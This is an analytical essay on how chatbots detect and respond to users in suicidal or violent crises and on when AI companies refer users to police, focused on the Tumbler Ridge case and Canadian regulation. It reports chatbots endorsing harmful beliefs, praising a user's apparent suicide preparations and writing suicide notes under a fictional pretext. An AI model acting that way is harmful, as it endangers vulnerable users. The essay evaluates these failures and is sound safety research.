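The most useful recent test for this question, *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026), graded recognition and behaviour separately. The researchers, from Singapore's media and technology regulator and the research organisation FAR.AI, simulated six people, from a teenager to an elderly widow, both when having suicidal thoughts and when planning suicide. They ran 960 conversations of 20 turns with the public versions of six products, including three Character.AI characters.

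The researchers classed a conversation as fully recognised if at least 60% of the chatbot's replies to signs of risk matched the seriousness of those signs. They also counted harmful behaviours, such as belittling the person's distress, endorsing harmful beliefs or acting as a substitute for professional care.

| Product | Fully recognised: suicidal thoughts | Fully recognised: planning | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviours |
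|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 77% | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 97% | 36% |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 70% | 83% |
| Character.AI (three characters) | 62% to 88% | 17% to 28% | 85% to 93% |

Among the general chatbots, recognition was only weakly associated with safer replies, so a company that reports only how many crises its system detects leaves out much of what matters to the user. Grok recognised most crises but still behaved harmfully in most conversations. Claude recognised fewer planning cases than Gemini but did much less harm. Part of Claude's drop in recognition at the planning stage may come from a stricter scoring rule, since a conversation did not count as fully recognised if Claude missed a single planning message.

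Companion apps were often warm but rarely offered practical help. Their crisis referral rate was 5.4%, compared with 82.9% for the general chatbots. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reported a similar pattern in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help.

Six experts reviewed the definitions that Liao and colleagues used, but not the automated judge's verdicts on the conversations. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the large gap between the best and worst products.

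### Signs that build up over weeks

AI models seem to detect warning signs best when it is nearly too late to help. In tests by Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, GPT-5 improved the situation in 76% of its replies to early signs and 93% of its replies at the fourth stage of a crisis. In one scenario, a user described setting their bills to pay automatically, writing down their passwords and leaving documents in a folder for a niece. Google's Gemma 3 called this practical and brave and did not ask why the user was doing it.

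The low scores for early signs may be partly unfair. The judge, unlike the chatbot, received a description of the scenario that included its expected bad outcome. A reply to an apparently ordinary message about bills looks worse to someone who knows that outcome. The researchers also wrote the users' messages in advance, so a user kept getting worse however well the chatbot responded.

Experts find the early stage difficult too. Only four of the six who advised Liao and colleagues agreed with their definition of "early signs", while at least five agreed with the definition of each more serious level. Developers would therefore have to decide what counts as a problem at that stage before they could train a classifier to catch problems sooner.

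Simulated users also imitate guarded people poorly. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), most of them at the mental health company Spring Health, developed VERA-MH, a suicide-risk test whose simulated users differ in how openly they disclose their thoughts. According to *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians' ratings exactly matched the intended level of disclosure less than half the time. People who hint at suicide without mentioning it are the hardest to detect, so a test that portrays them inaccurately could make a detector look better than it is.

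None of the tests described here comes close to the length of six weeks of nightly conversation. Most of the test conversations lasted about 10 to 20 turns, which some users reach within a day. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that concerning behaviour increased even within 10 turns, and that it rose fastest with users who had mania or psychosis. OpenAI has estimated that its models stayed over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations, and in 2026 it said it was developing new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health.

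In principle, combining weak signs over time could help a great deal. At a base rate of 0.07%, the odds that a given user is affected start at about 1 to 1,430. Suppose that each sign, such as a later bedtime or fewer mentions of friends, is three times as common among affected users as among others. The odds after several independent signs would be:

five signs: 3⁵ ÷ 1,430 = 243 ÷ 1,430, or about 1 to 6

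seven signs: 3⁷ ÷ 1,430 = 2,187 ÷ 1,430, or about 3 to 2

The factor of three is made up, and the requirement that the signs be independent is hard to meet. The user with the secret mission might show seven signs by the fourth week, but so might someone with insomnia who is writing a novel about a prophet. If one cause produces several of the signs, counting each as separate evidence makes the system far too confident.

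### Fiction and unfamiliar language

A request for a fictional suicide note may come from a novelist or from a suicidal person who says it is for a novel. Flagging every such request would annoy many writers, but ignoring them all would give people in danger an easy way around the safeguards. Transluce found that recent models almost never endorsed suicide but would still help with creative writing when details suggested that the story was about the user's own death. In Axios' *Study* (2026), Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, said that models "aren't great at detecting that." Some replies recommended support but also supplied the requested text, so a test that looked only for a helpline number would have passed them.

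The easiest solution is to ask the user whether any of the story is about them. Some people will lie, but the question barely inconveniences a writer, and the reply gives the model more evidence than the story alone.

Warning signs are harder to detect in roleplay because a companion app may treat the whole relationship as fiction. Liao and colleagues tested three Character.AI characters, and the one presented as a therapist most often produced five or more harmful behaviours, doing so in 92.5% of conversations. A user could easily take a therapist character's reassurance more seriously than a cheerleader's.

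Differences in language and culture cause errors that are harder to notice. People in many cultures describe depression mainly as tiredness or pain, and a religious claim that alarms a reviewer in California may be unremarkable elsewhere. Liao and colleagues designed their simulated users for Singapore, where people speak English, Mandarin, Malay, Tamil and Singlish, a local form of English. But their main results don't compare languages, and they list multilingual settings as future work.

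Small differences in the false-positive rate between languages could greatly change the share of flags that are correct. If the first hypothetical detector wrongly flagged 3% of healthy Tamil speakers instead of 1%, only about 2% of its flags in Tamil would be true cases. A global average would hide this, because Tamil speakers would be a small share of users.

### Finding the cases that a system misses

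Testing a live system is harder than testing a model, because outsiders see only whether a warning arrives. OpenAI, for example, can notify parents who have linked their accounts to a teenager's. According to eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*, software flags a conversation and trained staff review it before anyone contacts the parents.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes tests with more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a version for teenagers in August 2026. The institute is part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media and gets some of its funding from AI companies. Its testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, but no parent received an alert. Overall, 450 prompts triggered two parent alerts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's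 Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive subjects. ChatGPT also failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers thought necessary.

The institute infers that alerts depend more on an account's history than on the severity of what a teenager writes. Using history is sensible for harms that develop slowly, but it would miss a teenager who mentions suicide on the first night of use.

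OpenAI disputes the findings. It told Fried (*Not safe for kids*, 2026) that many of the tests took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. That could explain many of the missing alerts, and repeating the tests a day later would show whether it does. OpenAI also said that in its larger data, helpline information appeared more often for users under 18. This reply is weaker because such counts, like the yearly referral figures in California and Washington, leave out the people a system missed.

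Counting those misses takes a lot of work, even for the company. In the first hypothetical example, the detector misses 56,000 people among the roughly 790 million users it does not flag. Reviewers would have to check a random million of them to find about 70 missed cases. They could find more by focusing on conversations that scored just below the cutoff, but they would still miss anyone whose messages the software scored as ordinary.

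Working backwards from known harm would help with that group. When a family reports a death or hospital admission, independent clinicians could check, with the necessary consent, whether and when the system flagged the person and what happened next. This would separate people the software missed from people it flagged without anyone responding, which is what the Raines allege happened to their son. It would not measure false positives.

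## When to tell police, family or other outsiders

After a reviewer confirms that a flagged conversation is worrying, someone has to decide whether to tell anyone outside the company. Much of the debate about this decision now centres on a school shooting in Canada.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's response in a letter to Canadian ministers dated 26 February. Human reviewers considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the account to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police because the reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning" of violence.

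On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. According to the Government of British Columbia, the victims included an educator and five children aged 11 to 13, and another 27 people were wounded. After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI found a second account that its system for catching banned users had missed, and shared it with the police.

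BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reported in March that OpenAI had not shown the conversations to the public or the Canadian government. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether the reviewers had misapplied a reasonable standard or correctly applied a bad one. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that a US federal judge has refused to keep the conversations fully sealed and will allow only narrow redactions, so outsiders may soon find out.

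### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account today. The company had made its criteria more flexible, with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. A conversation can now qualify for referral even if the user never discusses the target, means and timing of an attack. The change is sensible because people can be dangerous without typing out a complete plan.

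However, the risk must still be "imminent and credible", and the attack came eight months after the ban, so it was hardly imminent in June 2025 in the ordinary sense. OpenAI may now interpret "imminent" very broadly, or its staff may find the old messages more alarming because they know what happened next. When someone dwells on violence for months, it is probably better to judge how serious and persistent their intention looks than how soon an attack seems likely.

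O'Leary dated the work with experts to "several months" before the letter. If the new criteria were in use before 10 February, reviewing accounts banned under the old ones might have led OpenAI to report this one to the police in time. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, later said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had agreed to review old cases under the new standard. A company spokesperson did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit.

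### Causing an attack and failing to report one

Whether ChatGPT contributed to the attack is a separate question from whether OpenAI should have reported the attacker. A company could be at fault for not reporting an attacker even if it was not to blame for the attack. Gomez and colleagues tested a framework that discarded this case at the causation question. A framework like that would miss even a very serious failure to escalate.

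The lawsuits raise both questions. According to Bot Mutiny, victims and their relatives accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the attacker. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT refused the attacker's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. If these figures are right, they help the company on the first question but may hurt it on the second. Some of the refusals may have been trivial, but 1,800 of them would be a warning sign, and software could easily count them.

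The litigation has grown since the first families sued, with 37 claims against OpenAI and Altman as of September (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province has since become a plaintiff too.

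OpenAI wants the American courts to dismiss the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Proctor, 2026) reports that the company's lawyers argued in September that any legal action belonged in British Columbia. On 7 December they argued that OpenAI had no legal duty to alert the police, and specifically that it does not have a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn". The courts have not yet ruled on that argument.

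### The therapist's duty to protect

The therapist's duty comes from a California case, *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In 1969 a student, Prosenjit Poddar, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could readily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained Poddar but released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her about two months later.

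The California Supreme Court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim of a patient who presents a serious danger of violence. The duty applies if the therapist recognises the danger or, by the standards of the profession, should have. Reasonable care may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step. State legislators later limited therapists' liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim.

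The law does not normally hold people responsible for a stranger's crimes, but the court made an exception because of the special relationship between therapist and patient. A therapist has met the patient, knows some of their history, is trained to judge danger and can ask more questions at the next session. A chatbot company may have only a transcript and an email address, and with so many users, most of its automatic flags could be wrong.

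These differences are a strong argument against making a company liable for every threat in its logs. They are a weaker defence once an employee has read a conversation and banned the user for it, because the company has then singled out one user from hundreds of millions and can no longer explain its silence by how many users it has.

Giving OpenAI the same duty as a therapist might not have helped in Tumbler Ridge. If the attacker never identified a victim to ChatGPT, even a therapist would not have been liable under California's statute. OpenAI's voluntary criteria are now broader in that they don't require a target. Tarasoff's death also shows that calling the police isn't always enough.

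### Referrals since the attack

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, roughly one for every five million weekly users. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists only 28 emergency government requests for user data in the first half of the year, so most such cases seem to start with the company's own monitoring.

The number of referrals doesn't show whether they were justified. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI did not disclose how many led to arrests, which countries they concerned or how the total compared with earlier quarters. The company did say that referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to news reports as support.

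One of those reports concerned a Brazilian farmer accused of spending two months discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian government, and the farmer spent 54 days in custody. He is now under a court order to stay away from his son and wears an electronic bracelet. If the accusation is true, the referral may have saved a child's life. The farmer's lawyer denies the accusation and says OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies. Investigators should have both, because the replies could show whether the chatbot encouraged the plan, discouraged it or treated it as fiction.

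OpenAI is also adding steps short of a referral. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation automatically if the user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone. After several such endings, the company may pause the account. This could interrupt a dangerous train of thought, but it also stops the company from seeing what the user writes next. The Tumbler Ridge attacker had a second account, and a determined user could also switch to a competitor. When the company pauses an account, a reviewer should therefore consider a referral as well.

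OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026. According to Rijo, the company has not committed to including referrals by country, account bans or the number of conversations it ended.

Anthropic has also been making referrals. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two cases from local and technology news reports. In one, a user told Claude on a Friday in August that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic told the San Francisco police the following Tuesday morning and banned the account. The man said he had been joking, and the police had not arrested him by early September.

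*Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the other case. A Florida woman told Claude that she would shoot up a sheriff's office, and the next night she wrote that she had a new gun. Automated monitoring flagged the messages, human reviewers read them, and Anthropic reported her to the police. Deputies arrested her at home. She told investigators that she used Claude as a diary, and she now faces a second-degree felony charge.

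The San Francisco report took about four days, which would be dangerously slow for an imminent threat, though Anthropic said its process had worked as intended. Brinsa's main complaint is that the company's policies describe what it may do but not who decides, how quickly or at what threshold.

Other reports suggest that Anthropic sometimes reports weak threats to the authorities. *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026), from the small local news site The San Francisco Focal, counts at least nine police reports this year about threats to the company's staff and offices. Five involved threats made in Claude conversations, and Anthropic identified the users to police even when its own security staff doubted the threats. South Korean police acted on data that Anthropic had sent to the FBI but found no dangerous materials, according to Radar Digital's *Threat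 made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (2026).

When a user threatens an AI company's staff, the company is both the possible victim and the judge of whether the threat is credible. This gives it a reason to be less cautious about the user's privacy than it might be if the target were a stranger. Publishing how many referrals concern threats against the company would help outsiders check for this.

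### Danger to oneself and danger to others

Companies are much more willing to call the police about a threat to others than about a suicidal user. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) mentions law enforcement only for harm to others. Combined with the parental alerts that Constantin describes, the company's approach looks like this:

| Situation | Who OpenAI may tell |
|---|---|
| An adult is in distress or may harm themselves | A contact the user has chosen, under a feature OpenAI announced in April 2026 |
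| A teenager with a linked account shows signs of acute distress | Parents, after human review |
| OpenAI deactivates a teenager's linked account over violence | Parents, since July 2026 |
| A user poses an imminent and credible risk to others | Police |

Parents can't read the conversations, and OpenAI says it tells them only what they need to keep the teenager safe. This protects some privacy, but an alert can still endanger a teenager who is distressed about a violent parent, or who has told ChatGPT something their family would punish them for. Reviewers should therefore be able to contact someone else in such cases. Alerts also depend on the system detecting the crisis, and the Youth AI Safety Institute's testers say it often failed to do so.

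American law makes a similar distinction. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeal court refused to extend the *Tarasoff* duty to a case where the patient was a danger only to herself. One reason for the distinction is that a potential murder victim has no say in whether the conversation stays private, while a suicidal user may still be able to choose help. But the same user can pose both risks, and the Tumbler Ridge attacker also died by suicide. Reviewers who settle on one risk too early could miss the other.

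For adults, a trusted contact is a promising compromise because the user agrees to it in advance. But users have to choose someone while they are well, and the most isolated may have nobody to choose.

The invented user with the secret mission would not meet OpenAI's criteria for a police referral in any of the six weeks, because they threaten no one. If they had named a trusted contact before the first week, an alert could reach that person in the sixth, when the user mentions not wanting to live. Even a friend the user had cut off might be glad to learn why, and could visit. An alert in the third week would be more useful, but OpenAI would have to treat a delusion as a reason to contact someone. If the user began to describe a particular person as an obstacle to the mission, reviewers would have to consider the police, even without an explicit threat.

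### The cost of waiting and the cost of calling

People can die if a referral comes too late, which is a good reason to accept weaker evidence when the feared harm is a killing. But a needless referral exposes the user's private thoughts to strangers, may lead to a criminal charge over words they never meant, and can bring armed officers to the home of someone in crisis. In the *Washington Post*'s database of fatal police shootings in the United States, about a fifth of the people killed had a known mental illness.

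Fear of referrals may also stop people from asking for help. If part of a chatbot's appeal is that no human seems to be listening, some users will say less once they learn that a stranger may read their messages and call the police.

Evidence from therapy suggests that this concern is realistic. The economist Griffin Edwards compared American states that introduced *Tarasoff*-style laws at different times and estimated in 2014 that a mandatory duty to warn raised homicides by about 5%. Patients may have stopped confiding in therapists, or therapists may have avoided treating dangerous patients. A comparison between states can't rule out other explanations, and chatbot users may behave differently, but the result is a reason to doubt that more reporting always saves lives.

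Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, raises a broader privacy objection. He told BetaKit that people would be reluctant to have Google monitor their emails and report on them, and that chatbots are not significantly different. The technology commentator Amber Mac disagrees, because chatbots are designed to be agreeable and persuasive. Mac has a point about responsibility, since an email provider doesn't write the replies. But that is mainly a reason to make a chatbot's replies safer, and it doesn't make the user's messages less private.

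The disagreement is partly about whom to tell. If a company can only stay silent or call the police, it must either set the threshold so high that it misses people like the Tumbler Ridge attacker, or so low that it sends officers to people who are merely desperate. With more options, it can match the response to the danger. A serious and persistent intention to kill someone else seems enough for a police referral, even without a date or a named victim. For a suicidal adult, it is usually better to first call a contact the person has chosen or a mental health crisis team, and to call emergency services only as a last resort, when an attempt appears to be under way. Reviewers would still face difficult judgments, but fewer of their mistakes would send armed police to someone's home.

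### Who should set the standard

**A legal duty.** Eby has called for a national threshold at which all AI companies must report people who are planning violence, with consequences if they don't, according to Global News' *AI minister wants more clarity on OpenAI's changes after Tumbler Ridge* (2026). This would prevent companies from quietly setting their own thresholds. American law already requires online services to report any child sexual abuse material they find, though not to search for it, and OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. But a reviewer can usually recognise an illegal image by looking at it, whereas reporting a threat requires predicting what someone will do. If the law punished companies only for failing to report, they would refer far too many people.

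Canada's federal government proposed a weaker measure in June. *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) would create a Digital Safety Commission and require it to issue guidelines on when services "should notify" the Royal Canadian Mounted Police about content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of someone killing or seriously injuring another person. This threshold is lower than OpenAI's because it doesn't require the risk to be imminent, but the bill itself doesn't make notification compulsory. It also doesn't require companies to search for harmful content, so a company that monitored less would have less to report.

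British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). Critics worry that it goes too far. A commentary in the Epoch Times warns that vague duties and fines of up to 3% of global revenue will give companies strong reasons to be overly cautious. The Department of Justice Canada's official review lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable searches among the rights the bill may affect. In early December, while a parliamentary committee was still holding hearings, *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (Geist, 2026) criticised the bill for leaving so many issues to later regulations.

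Solomon has asked for more clarity about how OpenAI applies its thresholds and reviews cases, and the company has offered to help develop best practices for the industry. Bill C-34 would go further and require each regulated chatbot service to disclose its criteria for notifying the police, "if any", and how many notifications it made. Companies can reasonably keep the details of their detection software secret, but publishing a general rule, such as that a user can be reported to the police without having named a target, would do little to help dangerous users avoid detection.

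Solomon said he would ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute to examine a report from OpenAI on how it identifies high-risk users. The digital rights group OpenMedia wants the proposed commission to be more independent (Schuler, *OpenMedia to CHPC*). Bill C-34 would let accredited researchers request data from companies, but it would bar companies from telling them anything about the circumstances of a police notification. This would protect investigations and privacy, but only the commission could then judge whether individual referrals were sensible, so its independence matters a great deal.

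**An audit of missed and mistaken referrals.** The review of old cases that Solomon described is the closest any of these parties has come to this option. It would look for people OpenAI should have reported, but not for people it reported needlessly. A fuller audit would take a random sample of cases that reviewers had closed without a referral and ask independent experts to judge them again without knowing what happened next. It would also follow up every referral to learn whether the police confirmed a danger, what they did and whether the person came to harm.

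The police would have to share those outcomes, at least with the auditor. Companies might resist an audit because the results could be used against them in court, so legislators could offer some protection for errors that a company finds and reports itself. An audit would do more than the other three options to show whether the threshold is too high or too low. A legal duty would be much easier to design after a year or two of audit results, although the families in Tumbler Ridge could reasonably answer that companies have already had long enough to learn.
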